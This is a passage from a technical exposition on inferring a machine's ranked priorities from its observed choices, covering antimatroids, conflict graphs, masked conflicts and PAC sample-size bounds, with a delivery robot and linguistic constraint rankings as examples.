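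Each statement alone leaves twelve orders, and nine orders satisfy both:

| Top norm | Remaining orders |
|---|---|
| S | STPQ, STQP, SPTQ, SPQT, SQTP, SQPT |
| T | TSPQ, TSQP, TPSQ |

Merchant and Riggle give the total as nine in one place and seven in another, but the count of seven omits two orders that satisfy both statements. The greedy algorithm puts S and T on one level and P and Q on the next, an arrangement that covers only four of the nine orders.

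### Why a list of pairs is not enough

A list of the pairs whose ranking is the same in every remaining order can leave out part of what the data show. In this example the list has one entry, S above Q. Twelve orders have S above Q, but the choice at the red light rules out the three of them that put P at the top.

A set of pairwise rankings that leaves some pairs open is a partial order, which one can draw as a diagram with lines leading down from higher norms to lower ones. Such a diagram can show that S outranks P and Q, because that is two pairwise rankings, but it can't show that S or T outranks P. It can include a line from S to P, from T to P, or both, but it can't show only that at least one of those lines exists.

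Top sets describe the remaining orders exactly. An order's top sets are the empty set, the set containing its highest norm, the set containing its highest two, and so on up to the full set. For example, the order T, P, S, Q has the top sets {}, {T}, {T, P}, {T, P, S} and {T, P, S, Q}. Together, the nine remaining orders have eleven of the sixteen possible sets of norms as top sets. The missing ones are {P}, {Q}, {P, Q}, {T, Q} and {T, P, Q}. We can recover the nine orders by starting from the empty set and adding one norm at a time, without ever forming a missing set.

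Merchant and Riggle prove that such a collection is always an antimatroid, a structure that mathematicians have studied since 1940. An antimatroid is a collection of sets with these properties:

- It contains the empty set and the full set.
- From any non-empty set in the collection, one can remove some element and get another set in the collection.
- Combining any two sets in the collection gives a set that is also in the collection.

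The last property is the most important, and top sets have it because we can combine two orders. If one remaining order starts with the norms in X and another starts with those in Y, we can build a new order by listing the norms in X as the first order ranks them, then the rest of Y as the second order ranks them, then everything else as the first order does. Each norm in the new order comes after everything that outranked it in the order it was copied from, so if a statement requires a W norm above it, one is still there. The new order therefore satisfies every statement and starts with the norms in X and Y combined.

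Conversely, for every antimatroid there is a set of ranking statements that produces it. The sets of orders that observations can leave open are therefore exactly those given by antimatroids. For example, no set of choices could leave open only the order S, T, P, Q and its reverse. {S} and {Q} would both be top sets, so {S, Q} would have to be one too, but neither order starts with those two norms. An observer who can't decide between an order and its reverse also can't rule out some of the orders in between.

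Partial orders are a special case in which the norms shared by any two top sets also form a top set. The robot's example breaks this rule, because {S, P} and {T, P} are top sets but {P} is not.

### Counting and sampling

The observer can measure progress by the number of orders that remain, and can use top sets to count them without listing them. The number of ways to reach a top set is the sum of the numbers for the top sets it contains that are one norm smaller. In the example, there are four ways to reach {S, T, P}, three to reach {S, T, Q} and two to reach {S, P, Q}, so there are nine ways to reach {S, T, P, Q}. Twenty norms have at most about a million top sets, which a computer can process quickly, but forty norms may have a trillion.

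No one has found an efficient general method for counting the orders that fit the data. Counting the orders that fit a partial order is #P-complete (van der Hoog and Rutschmann, 2024, *Tight Bounds for Sorting Under Partial Information*), so an efficient method would also solve a large family of other counting problems, including many that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. Allowing either-or statements can't make the general problem easier, because it still includes every partial order.

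For partial orders, efficient methods can estimate the logarithm of the count to within a factor of two. This is enough to estimate roughly how many more pairwise comparisons the observer needs, but it leaves the count itself very uncertain. If about a million orders remain, the estimate could be anywhere from a million to a trillion.

Often the observer needs only the share of remaining orders with some property, such as P outranking Q, rather than the count. A random sample is enough to estimate that share. If the observer draws a thousand of the remaining orders with equal probability, the estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true share.

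Drawing the sample by running the greedy algorithm and choosing the next norm at random whenever several are available can produce every remaining order, but not with equal probability. In the example, the algorithm starts with S half the time, although six of the nine orders start with S. It produces T, P, S, Q a quarter of the time instead of a ninth, because that path has fewer choices later.

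The observer can correct for this by weighting each order by the product of the numbers of norms available at each step. T, P, S, Q had two norms available at the first step, two at the second and one at each later step, so its weight is 4. Each order that starts with S has a weight of 12. The average weight over many runs is also an unbiased estimate of the number of remaining orders, which is nine in this example. With many norms, however, a few orders may have such large weights that the estimate becomes unreliable.

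### What every remaining order agrees on

An observer can often predict a choice without knowing the full order, because all the remaining orders lead to the same decision. Wilson and colleagues prove that a simple test identifies these cases. The observer adds the opposite of the predicted decision to the data and runs the greedy algorithm. If the algorithm fails, no remaining order allows the opposite decision.

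Suppose, in the nine-order example, that the robot will be late unless it runs a red light and endangers somebody. If it did not wait, that would show that P outranks both S and T. When the observer adds this statement, every norm has an L somewhere and the algorithm fails at once, so the robot will certainly wait. Yet neither "S outranks P" nor "T outranks P" holds in all nine orders, so an observer who kept only the pairwise rankings would have considered the decision open.

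The same test works for a pair of norms. Ten norms form 45 pairs, each with two directions to test, so 90 quick runs show which pairs have an order that the data determine. Some of the other pairs will remain undetermined however long the observer waits, because the two norms never conflict in a way that would reveal their ranking.

Even drawing only the conclusions that hold in every remaining order depends on the assumption that the agent has a strict order. Wilson (2014), in *Preference Inference Based on Lexicographic Models*, calls this assumption "adventurous" and illustrates it with a user choosing a hotel. The user prefers a luxury hotel in the city centre without a pool to a medium-quality one outside the centre with a pool. Among hotels with pools, the user prefers a medium-quality one in the centre to a luxury one outside it. The system also assumes that a pool never makes a hotel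 worse.

If the user has a strict order, location must come first. Quality can't, because the user chose the higher-quality hotel once and the lower-quality one once, and the pool can't, because the user gave it up in the first choice. The user would then prefer a medium-quality hotel in the centre without a pool to a luxury one outside with a pool. But the user might instead add up points, with 2 for luxury, 3 for the centre and 4 for a pool. These points also fit both choices and the assumption about pools, but under them the luxury hotel outside the centre wins by 6 points to 3.

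Wilson proves that assuming a strict order supports every conclusion that assuming added points does, and sometimes more. He also gives an efficient test for the strict case that works even when the system doesn't know in advance which values the user likes. The extra conclusions help a website decide which hotel to show next, but they are riskier for someone certifying how a machine will behave, unless there is separate evidence that the machine follows a strict order.

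A much smaller relaxation also changes what can be inferred from a choice. Wilson and colleagues consider agents that may put several criteria on the same level and add up the violations there. In their example, three options have violations of (0, 2, 1), (2, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0) on three criteria, and the user prefers the first option to the second. Under a strict order, the first criterion must outrank the other two, so the user also prefers the first option to the third. But if the first and third criteria share a level, the totals on that level are 1, 2 and 1. The first option still beats the second, but it ties with the third.

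Testing a conclusion is also computationally much harder when criteria can share a level. For strict orders, the time needed grows in proportion to the number of criteria times the number of observed preferences. If even two criteria may share a level, the problem becomes coNP-complete, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP.

### Deciding when the orders disagree

Suppose an engineer is building a substitute for the robot and has only the two statements that leave nine orders possible. The substitute must choose between endangering somebody, running a light, arriving late and making noise, each of which breaks exactly one rule. A robot with a strict order would break its lowest-ranked rule, which is quiet in four of the nine orders, punctuality in three, traffic signals in two and safety in none. The engineer can therefore rule out endangering somebody, but cannot tell which of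 the other three options the robot would choose.

When no option is best in every order, one can consider the options that are best in at least one order, or the undominated options, which no single alternative beats in every order. Here both groups contain the same three options: running a light, arriving late and making noise.

The two groups can differ when one of the options is a compromise. The mixed route, for example, was less noisy than the lane and less late than the ring road. It is never best under a strict order, so it belongs only to the second group, but it comes second whichever of P and Q ranks higher. Somebody predicting the robot's choice should exclude it, but somebody who has to act on the robot's priorities without knowing them might reasonably choose it, because it is the only route that can't be the worst.

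The engineer's best way to deal with the remaining options is to put the conflict to the original robot, if it is still running and there is time. The substitute could also abstain and hand the decision to a person, which works well if open conflicts are rare.

Another approach is to average over the remaining orders. If they all count equally, making noise is the most likely choice, since four of the nine orders lead to it, more than lead to any other action. This is a sensible way to predict what the robot will do, but the numbers depend on treating all orders as equally likely beforehand. For example, S outranks P in eight of the nine orders, although no observed conflict set S alone against P. An engineer who thinks that delivery companies tend to put punctuality first should give the ninth order more weight.

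Finally, the substitute could take the option that would do least harm if the engineer's guess about the order is wrong. The order ranks the norms without measuring how bad each violation is, so the engineer has to judge which option is safest. In this case it is probably also making noise, but this approach and averaging can easily lead to different choices. If running a light were preferable under eight of nine orders and being late under the other, averaging would lead the substitute to run the light, while a careful engineer might still prefer being late.

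### Defaults that nobody chose

Software that returns a single order has to rank even the pairs of norms that the data leave open, and the user may not notice how it does this. Recursive Constraint Demotion, for example, puts each norm on the highest level that the data allow, so a norm that has never lost a conflict ends up at the top, even if it has never been in one.

Other versions have other defaults. Wilson and colleagues suggest breaking ties by taking the criteria in a fixed sequence. If the observer of the robot's first two choices uses alphabetical order, the result is S, P, Q, T. Traffic signals are now at the bottom instead of sharing the top level, although the data are the same.

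Tesar and Smolensky also have a version that starts with some ranking and, whenever an observation contradicts it, moves constraints down as little as possible. As Eisner notes, its advantage is that a ranking is always available. But if no observation bears on a pair of constraints, their order may be left over from the starting ranking. An observer who starts with the order in a company's published principles could therefore take parts of it as confirmed when the data never tested them.

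A simple precaution is to run the algorithm twice, with opposite rules for breaking ties. If two norms change places, the data leave their order open. This doesn't replace the full test, because a pair that keeps its order may still be open, but it exposes the most obvious artefacts of tie-breaking.

People who learn from ambiguous data face the same problem. *The Irreducible Uncertainty of Ranking and Ordering* gives an example from speech. Suppose a learner notices that speakers keep the consonant at the end of a word, although the language has a constraint against ending a syllable in a consonant. Speakers may keep it because of a constraint against deleting any consonant, or because of one that protects only the ends of words. Both explanations fit everything the learner has heard, but they differ on a new word with a syllable-final consonant in the middle. The general constraint would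 keep that consonant, while the narrower one would let it disappear.

The robot's choice at the red light also leaves the order open. It waited when running the light would have endangered a pedestrian, so safety (S) or traffic signals (T) must outrank punctuality (P). At an empty crossing, it will wait if T outranks P and drive through if only S does. Watching it wait at a hundred busy crossings can't settle which is true, because it would wait at those crossings in either case.

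Karthik Durvasula and Adam Liter reported experiments in 2020 in which people favoured simple generalisations from ambiguous data about speech sounds. If the same is true of norms, observers will tend to settle on the explanation that is easiest to state, such as "it stops at red lights", and may not notice that another fits equally well. This is a guess, because the experiments were about language.

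## Rule pairs that never come into conflict

More data of the same kind may not reduce the remaining orders to one. To recover the full order, the observer needs to see choices in specific conflicts between rules, and we can identify exactly which ones.

### The condition for a full order

Number the norms from the top of the true order, so that norm 1 ranks highest and norm n lowest. The order then has n − 1 adjacent pairs: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on. The data determine the full order exactly when, for each adjacent pair, they include a comparison with these features:

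- Every norm above the pair is indifferent.
- The upper norm of the pair favours the chosen option.
- The lower norm of the pair favours the rejected option.

Norms below the pair can favour either option or neither. For the robot, whose true order is S, T, P, Q, the observer needs these three comparisons:

| Adjacent pair | S | T | P | Q | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and T | W | L | any | any | The robot runs a red light because it is blocking a fire exit that people need |
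| T and P | e | W | L | any | The robot waits at a red light and arrives late |
| P and Q | e | e | W | L | The robot takes the noisy lane to arrive on time |

To see why each comparison is necessary, suppose the data contain nothing like the second row, and swap T and P to get the order S, P, T, Q. The swap can change a choice only when S is indifferent and T and P favour different options. If S distinguishes the options, it decides under both orders. If S is indifferent and only one of T and P distinguishes them, that norm decides under both orders, and if neither does, Q decides. If T and P favour the same option, the robot takes it under both orders. When S is indifferent and T and P disagree, the robot takes the option T favours, because it ranks T higher, and that choice would be an instance of the second row. Since the data contain no such choice, the swapped order fits everything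 the observer has seen.

The three comparisons are sufficient because the order can be worked out from the lowest pair up. In the third row, P is the only norm that favours the chosen option, so P outranks Q. In the second row, Q may also favour the chosen option, in which case we can infer only that T or Q outranks P. Since Q ranks below P, T must outrank P. In the first row, P and Q may both favour the chosen option, but both rank below T, so only S can outrank T. With more norms, the same step repeats up to the top of the order. The Swedish voicing analysis worked the same way.

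A single comparison can establish the order of only one adjacent pair, because the highest norm that distinguishes its options must be the upper norm of that pair. Ordering ten norms therefore requires at least nine comparisons, although the norms form 45 pairs. One choice can supply several of these comparisons if the chooser rejects several options. The night delivery alone showed that T outranks P and that P outranks Q.

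Linguists have derived the same condition geometrically. In *The Mother of All Tableaux*, Merchant and Prince (2016) treat each ranking as a point and connect two points if their rankings differ only by a swap of two adjacent constraints. With four constraints there are 24 points, each with three neighbours. They prove that if such a swap changes the language, the old and new outputs tie on every constraint above the swapped pair, and the old output does better on one constraint in the pair while the new output does better on the other.

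They also prove that any two rankings that fit a consistent set of statements are connected by a series of swaps of adjacent norms, with every ranking along the way also fitting. So if any order besides the true one fits the data, at least one order a single swap away from the true one must fit too. An observer who has found an order of ten norms that fits can therefore check whether it is the only one by testing its nine neighbours instead of all 3,628,799 alternatives.

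### Which missing conflicts matter

Suppose the robot works in a town where each conflict is between two rules, and the observer can watch for as long as necessary. If every pair of rules eventually comes into conflict, the observer will recover the full order. If some pair never does, how much of the order the observer recovers depends on where those two rules rank.

For example, if the robot's fan is silent, waiting at a light makes no noise, so the traffic-signal rule (T) never conflicts with the quiet rule (Q). The observer can still recover the order from the robot's choices when T and Q each conflict with P, which ranks between them.

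If instead the town has no cobbled streets and the fast routes are as quiet as the slow ones, P and Q never conflict. They are adjacent in the true order, so no third rule can determine which ranks higher, and both S, T, P, Q and S, T, Q, P remain possible.

In another town, the robot's only noise may be its horn, which it uses only to warn people. Quiet then conflicts only with safety. The observer learns that S outranks T, T outranks P, and S outranks Q, so Q could be anywhere below S. Three orders remain: S, T, P, Q; S, T, Q, P; and S, Q, T, P.

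A norm that the observer left off the list can sometimes reveal how such a pair ranks. Suppose the robot in the town without cobbles also has a rule about saving its battery. If it drains the battery to arrive on time, punctuality outranks the battery rule. If it uses a noisy but efficient gear to save power at night, the battery rule outranks quiet. Together these choices show that punctuality outranks quiet, although the two never conflict. This works only if the new norm ranks between the other two.

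### The conflict graph

A conflict graph has one point for each norm and a line between two norms if some situation sets them against each other while the options are equal under every other norm. If the observer sees only conflicts of this kind, even unlimited data determine only the direction of each line, from the higher norm to the lower one. Two orders are indistinguishable when they give every line the same direction.

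The number of classes of orders that the observer can tell apart is the number of ways to direct the lines consistently with some order. A set of directions comes from at least one order exactly when it contains no cycle, such as S above T, T above P and P above S. Mathematicians call a set of directions without a cycle an acyclic orientation.

*Acyclic orientations of graphs* (Stanley, 1973) shows how to count acyclic orientations using colourings. For any graph, the number of ways to colour the points with k colours, so that no line joins two points of the same colour, is a polynomial in k. The absolute value of this polynomial at k = −1 is the number of acyclic orientations. Stanley applied this result to the question that arises here of how many classes the n! orderings of a graph's n points form, if two orderings belong together whenever they agree on every line.

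For four norms, the formula gives these results:

| Pairs that can conflict | Colourings with k colours | Value at k = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| All six | k(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3) | 24 |
| All but one | k(k − 1)(k − 2)² | 18 |
| Three, forming a path | k(k − 1)³ | 8 |

With all six pairs, the observer can tell all 24 orders apart. If one pair is missing, the two norms in that pair are adjacent in 12 of the orders. The observer can't distinguish two orders that differ only by swapping these norms, so the 12 orders form six classes of two. Each of the other 12 orders is its own class, which makes 18 classes in total. A path has three lines that can't form a cycle, so each line can point either way, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes.

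The classes can differ a lot in size. Suppose the path runs from S to T to P to Q, so that only S and T, T and P, and P and Q ever conflict. The robot's true order, S, T, P, Q, is alone in its class, so the observer can recover it completely. But if another robot in the same town has the order T, Q, S, P, the observer will learn only that T outranks S and P and that Q outranks P, which is true of five orders. How good a town is for learning priorities therefore depends partly on the priorities themselves.

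If every conflict involves safety, the graph is a star with S in the middle, and it also has eight classes. But every class now contains more than one order, because no path along the lines visits all four norms exactly once. The observer can therefore never recover the robot's complete order in this town.

Computer scientists face the same obstacle in the generalized sorting problem, where they must sort a list but can compare only certain pairs of items. Kuszmaul and Narayanan (2021), in *Stochastic and Worst-Case Generalized Sorting Revisited*, count an instance as valid only if each item can be compared with the next one in the true order. Otherwise, someone who made every permitted comparison might still not know the order. They mainly study how few comparisons are enough, which also matters to an observer who can choose the conflicts.

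An observer of norms has no guarantee that every two norms adjacent in the priority order can conflict. If twenty norms are in random order and each pair has an independent 90 percent chance of being able to conflict, the chance that all 19 adjacent pairs can conflict is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14 percent. When Kuszmaul and Narayanan study random graphs, they add any missing links between adjacent items so that the problem always has a solution.

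A single missing pair is less likely to leave the order open when there are more norms, because another norm is more likely to stand between the two. The order stays open exactly when the two norms are adjacent. We can count the orders of n norms in which this happens by treating the two as one block. There are (n − 1)! ways to arrange the block and the other norms, and two ways to arrange the norms within the block, so the two are adjacent in 2(n − 1)! of the n! orders, or a fraction 2/n. If all orders are equally likely, one missing pair therefore leaves the order open with probability 1/2 for four norms, 1/5 for ten and 1/10 for twenty.

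But a longer list also has more pairs that might never conflict. Twenty norms form 190 pairs, and if 19 of these never conflict, a random order will have 1.9 open adjacent pairs on average. These figures are only a benchmark, because in practice the pairs that never conflict are unlikely to be spread randomly over the order.

### When breaking a lower rule avoids the conflict

Two high-ranking norms may never come into conflict because the agent can always satisfy both by breaking a lower one. For example, the robot can nearly always stop, which makes it late but usually endangers nobody and never involves running a light. Since it ranks punctuality below both safety and traffic signals, it stops, and an observer can't tell which of those two it ranks higher. A robot that ranked punctuality highest would not stop, so it would sometimes have to choose between endangering somebody and running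 a light. Its choice would show whether it ranks safety above traffic signals.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a machine, because the machine's most important rules may all be prohibitions that it can satisfy by doing nothing. If it also ranks those rules above getting its work done, an observer can learn little about their order from its ordinary behaviour. The observer needs a situation in which doing nothing breaks one of the rules, like the fire exit in the first table.

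The same pattern occurs in language. In Polish, as Merchant and Prince describe it, one constraint requires neighbouring consonants such as *d* and *t* to match in voicing, and another protects the voicing of the consonant before the vowel. Speakers can always satisfy both by changing the other consonant, which violates a lower-ranked constraint against changing sounds. An observer therefore cannot tell from their speech which of the two ranks higher, and learns only that both rank at the top, followed by a third constraint and then a fourth. The robot's night delivery gave its observer the same kind of ranking. Merchant and Prince note that such structures have the same properties whether they concern syllables, legal decisions or the management of an ecosystem.

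Observed choices can leave much more of the ranking undetermined than the order of one pair. Riggle's syllable example has five constraints, which forbid deleting a sound, inserting a vowel, inserting a consonant, ending a syllable in a consonant, and starting a syllable with a vowel. The 120 possible rankings of these constraints yield only twelve languages, so different rankings often produce the same language.

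Suppose a word consists of a single vowel. Speakers can pronounce it as it is, delete it, or insert a consonant before it. Each option breaks a different constraint, so they choose the one that breaks the lowest-ranked of the three, and the order of the other two makes no difference. If a word ends in a consonant, they can keep the consonant, delete it, or add a vowel after it, and the choice again depends only on which of three constraints ranks lowest.

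Three outcomes for each word make nine combinations, which are the nine possible languages in the original version of the theory. A language that deletes the sound in both cases requires only that the constraint against deletion rank last, which is true of 24 rankings. Four of the other languages have 16 rankings each, and four have eight. Even someone who heard every possible word in one of these languages would still have at least eight possible rankings. Riggle gets twelve languages because he lets speakers choose among slightly more forms, so which rankings the data can distinguish depends on the available forms as well as the constraints.

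Riggle also notes that some words have a different form in each of the twelve languages, so hearing a speaker pronounce one of them is enough to identify the language. Several rankings can still fit that language, and hearing more speech would not help a learner choose between them.

### Masked conflicts

In a masked conflict, two norms disagree but a higher norm settles the choice, so an observer can't tell from the outcome which of the two has priority. An observer may see P and Q disagree every night without learning their order if one of the higher norms, S or T, settles the choice each time.

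In the extreme case, the highest norm distinguishes the options in every situation. Suppose the robot measures danger so precisely that no two routes are equally safe. It then always takes the safest route, and the other three rules never affect its behaviour. Every order with S at the top fits its choices, so at least six orders remain however long the observer watches. With ten norms, at least 9! = 362,880 would remain.

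Masked conflicts can also mislead an observer who counts how often each norm prevails. Suppose P and Q favour different routes in 1,000 choices, and the robot takes the faster, noisier route in 800 of them. The faster routes may be main roads with wide pavements, which are also safer, and the robot may have chosen them for safety. Each of the 800 choices therefore shows only that S or P outranks Q, and each of the other 200 shows only that S or Q outranks P. If S is at the top, all 1,000 choices are consistent with either order of P and Q, so the count doesn't establish that punctuality usually outranks quiet.

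Lower norms never cause masking. The condition for a full order requires every norm above an adjacent pair to be indifferent between the options, but norms below the pair may favour either one. For the lowest pair of ten norms, the other eight must all be indifferent. Masking therefore usually makes the bottom of an order the hardest part to observe. The top may also be hard to observe, because the agent can avoid the conflict altogether.

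An observer can look for choices in which the higher norms tie, but may find few if those norms are measured on fine scales. Rounding away small differences in risk creates ties, but unless the robot also ignores those differences, the observer will conclude that the robot made some choices for punctuality or quiet when it made them for safety.

One norm can mask another almost everywhere when the second is an exception to the first. Suppose the operator adds a rule that the robot should roll forward through a red light to let an ambulance pass. Obeying this rule always breaks the traffic rule. If the traffic rule ranks higher, the robot stays where it is, and the ambulance rule has no effect on its behaviour unless an even higher norm rules out staying. The observer can learn that the exception ranks below the traffic rule but not whether it ranks above or below quiet. Linguists have proved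 more generally that a specific constraint must outrank the general one it contradicts to have a visible effect, a result they named after the ancient Indian grammarian Pāṇini.

### When an open pair matters

Two orders that are indistinguishable in a set of situations predict the same choice in every one of them. So if an engineer builds a substitute for the robot and gets the order of P and Q wrong, the substitute will still make the same choices as the robot while it works in the town without cobbles. The usual check in machine learning, which tests a model on cases held back from training, won't reveal the mistake if those cases come from the same town, because both orders will score 100 percent however many cases there are.

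The mistake shows once the substitute moves to a town with cobbled lanes, where it makes the wrong choice in every conflict between P and Q that no higher norm settles. If these conflicts make up 5 percent of trips, its accuracy falls from 100 to 95 percent, and all its errors are of the same kind. An open pair can therefore cause errors only in particular situations. The engineer can work out in advance which ones, because they are those in which the remaining orders lead to different choices.

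A learner also can't tell which of two causes is responsible for an effect if the causes always occur together. *The Irreducible Uncertainty of Ranking and Ordering* describes an invented language in which long vowels are always stressed, stressed vowels are always long, and these vowels change from *a* to *e*. Either stress or length could be causing the change. Which one it is matters only for a form in which one occurs without the other.

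### Filling the gap

The most direct way to settle an open pair is to observe a new situation in which the two norms conflict. If the order of P and Q is open, the observer could send the robot down a street where the fast lane is cobbled, after checking that the routes tie on safety and traffic signals. One choice is enough if the robot makes no errors. This assumes that the robot's order is the same in the new situation as in the old ones. If the robot ranks quiet higher in residential streets than on an industrial estate, its choice shows only the order that applies where the test took place.

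Some conflicts are also too dangerous to stage. Nobody should block a real fire exit to find out whether the robot ranks safety above traffic signals. An engineer could simulate the scene instead, but would have to assume that the robot behaves the same in simulation as on the street.

A second source of information is what the agent or its makers say about its reasons. If the robot accurately reports that it waited at a busy crossing because of the light rather than the pedestrian, then T outranks P. A manual that lists punctuality before quiet could also settle the order of P and Q.

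This approach assumes that the stated reasons actually govern the choices. The observer can test this assumption on the pairs whose order the data determine. If the manual matches the robot's behaviour on five of the six pairs, the observer has some reason to trust it on the sixth. But the order of the sixth pair is undetermined because it has never affected a choice, so nobody would have had a chance to notice if the manual were wrong about it.

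The observer can also rely on a prior, a judgement made before seeing the data about which orders are more likely. Bayes' rule shows how much work the prior has to do. For any two orders A and B,

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If A and B are indistinguishable, they make the data equally probable, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds between them never change. An observer who initially thinks S, T, P, Q is nine times as likely as S, T, Q, P will still think so after a million deliveries in the town without cobbles. The deliveries may make the observer feel more confident about the order as a whole, but any confidence about the order of P and Q comes entirely from the initial judgement.

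Of these sources, only a new situation adds a choice to the data, so it is the best one to use when the test is safe and the agent is still available. Stated reasons are more useful for conflicts that nobody can responsibly stage. A prior is reasonable for predicting what the robot will do next, but anyone who relied on one to certify an order would have to disclose it, since someone with a different prior could certify the opposite order from the same behaviour.

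## How many observed cases are needed

When the data would eventually determine the order, the number of cases the observer needs depends on whether the goal is to predict most of the agent's choices or to recover its exact order. The simplest calculations assume that the agent makes no errors and that the observer does not choose the cases.

### Predicting most choices

Two numbers define this goal. The first, ε (epsilon), is the largest share of future cases the observer is willing to get wrong. The second, δ (delta), is the risk the observer accepts of doing worse than that because the observed cases happened to be unrepresentative. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the observer wants to be 95 percent sure of getting an order that predicts at least 90 percent of future choices.

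Suppose the observed cases come independently from the same source as the future ones, and the observer picks any order that fits them all. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, give a short proof of how many cases are enough for any finite set of hypotheses. For the n! orders of n norms, it goes like this:

1. Call an order bad if it mispredicts more than a share ε of cases. A bad order predicts a random case correctly with probability less than 1 − ε.
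2. It therefore fits all m observed cases with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are fewer than n! bad orders, so the probability that any of them fits is less than n! × e^(−εm).
4. This is at most δ if m is at least (ln n! + ln 1/δ)/ε.

With that many cases, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every order that fits them is good enough, so the observer can pick any of those orders. For ten norms, ln 10! is about 15.1 and ln 20 is about 3.0, so about 181 cases are enough. That is far fewer than the 3,628,800 possible orders, because each extra case multiplies a bad order's chance of fitting all the cases by less than 0.9.

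Increasing accuracy takes many more cases than increasing confidence. Reducing δ from 5 percent to 0.1 percent raises the number of cases from 181 to 220, while reducing ε from 10 percent to 1 percent raises it to 1,810. If only one situation in a hundred contains a conflict, an observer who wants to predict 90 percent of the conflicts correctly can get at most 0.1 percent of all situations wrong. That takes about 18,100 situations, about 181 of which contain a conflict.

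When several orders lead to the same behaviour, the observer can count the different behaviours instead of all n! orders. Riggle's syllable constraints have 120 rankings but produce twelve languages, so the number of cases falls from 78 to 55.

The cases must be independent. If the robot makes the same delivery by the same streets every evening, the observer may learn little more from 181 evenings than from one.

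The observer must also use a method that always finds an order that fits the choices when one exists. The greedy algorithm does this, but Schmitt and Martignon show that take-the-best, a heuristic from psychology, does not. Suppose the robot twice avoids a crowd by taking a quiet detour that makes it late, and on a third trip, with nobody in the way, takes a noisy lane to arrive on time. The chosen route was safer both times the routes differed in safety, quieter in two cases of three, and more punctual in one of three. Take-the-best ranks the norms by these proportions, so it puts safety first, quiet second and punctuality last, which contradicts the third choice. The greedy algorithm also puts safety first, but then removes the two choices that safety explains. Only the third choice remains, so the algorithm ranks punctuality above quiet.

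A better method might need far fewer than 181 cases, but any method needs at least 29 if the guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of cases. If slightly more than 10 percent of cases set P against Q and the rest contain no conflict, there is still a 5.2 percent chance after 28 cases that P and Q have never conflicted (0.9²⁸ = 0.052). The method must then rank one above the other by default, and it will mispredict more than 10 percent of the choices of agents with the opposite ranking.

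### The VC dimension of a strict order

Counting the orders ignores how similar many of them are. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the variety of a class of models more directly. It is the size of the largest set of cases that the models in the class can label in every possible way.

Among the robot's four rules, the three conflicts S against T, T against P, and P against Q have eight possible combinations of outcomes, and each combination comes from some order. If S against Q is added, some combinations become impossible, because Q can't outrank S when S outranks T, T outranks P, and P outranks Q. The same construction with n norms gives n − 1 conflicts, so the VC dimension is at least n − 1.

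Riggle proves that with n norms, the largest set of ranking statements that can be true or false in every combination has exactly n − 1 members. To see why it can't have more, we remove one statement from such a set. The removed statement gives some norm an L, so that norm can't be at the top when the statement is true. If every norm were the only possible top norm under some combination of the remaining statements, this would hold for the norm with the L too. Making the removed statement true in that combination would then leave no norm for the top, which contradicts the assumption that every combination is possible. So at least one norm is never the only possible top norm, and we can delete it without restricting the remaining statements. We can repeat this, removing one statement and one norm each time, until two norms are left. Two norms allow only one independent statement, so n norms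 allow at most n − 1.

In Schmitt and Martignon's problem, the learner may also have to learn which direction of each attribute is better. For example, it may know that customers care about the size of a car without knowing whether they prefer large or small ones. The VC dimension is then exactly n, at least for attributes with two values.

The VC dimension of priority orders over n attributes is at least n because there can be n pairs of options, each differing in only one attribute, with a different attribute for each pair. The direction of that attribute decides the pair, and the n directions are independent, so every combination of choices is possible. The VC dimension is at most n because a weighted sum can reproduce any priority order, using powers of two as weights and a minus sign for each reversed attribute, and weighted sums of this kind have VC dimension n.

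Not knowing the directions therefore adds only one to the VC dimension. In the counting argument, it multiplies the number of possible orders by 2ⁿ, which raises the number of cases required for ten attributes from 181 to 250.

### Why the simpler bound is smaller

Blumer and colleagues prove that a class of models is learnable from some fixed number of cases, whatever their source, exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. For a learner that always fits the data, they show that it is enough to have the larger of

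(4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε).

For ten norms, d is 9, and with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this gives about 5,056 cases. Riggle quotes the bound with smaller constants, (4/ε)(d ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ)), which gives about 1,871. Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs (1989), in *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, refined the proof and obtained a bound of about 1,132. All three are far above the 181 from simple counting, although the counting bound grows faster, roughly as n ln n, while the VC bounds grow in proportion to n.

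| Norms | Counting the orders | VC bound as Riggle quotes it | VC bound of Shawe-Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62 | 722 | 413 |
| 10 | 181 | 1,871 | 1,132 |
| 20 | 453 | 3,786 | 2,329 |
| 50 | 1,515 | 9,531 | 5,922 |

The difference comes from the constants. At this accuracy, each additional norm adds about 190 cases to the bound that Riggle quotes, however many norms there already are. In the counting bound, the nth norm adds 10 ln n cases, which is 23 for the tenth norm and 39 for the fiftieth. The counting bound doesn't exceed the one from Shawe-Taylor and colleagues until there are about 430,000 norms, or the one that Riggle quotes until there are more than 500 million.

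The large constants come from a step in the VC proofs that uses a general limit on how many ways a class of models can label m cases. This limit is (em/d)ᵈ, where d is the VC dimension of the class. For ten norms and 100 cases, it is about 21 trillion. But ten norms have fewer than four million possible orders, so these orders can label the cases in fewer than four million ways. The general limit is useful mainly for classes with infinitely many models, such as all possible weights, where the models can't be counted.

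Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that a well-designed method can avoid the factor of ln(1/ε) in the general VC bound for learners that fit the data. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), that result applies to learners that may predict with something outside the class, such as a vote among several orders. It may not apply to someone who has to state a single order. The same paper gives a growth rate of 1/ε² instead of 1/ε when no order fits all the data.

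Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues prove in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that, for some sources of cases, any method needs a number of cases that grows with d/ε, and therefore with the number of norms. But this part of the lower bound has a small constant. In the version that Blumer and colleagues cite, it is (d − 1)/(32ε), which is only 2.5 cases for ten norms and ε = 0.1.

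The counting bound is therefore the one to use for a list of norms that a person could read. It is also easier to explain to someone who has to rely on it.

### Recovering the exact order

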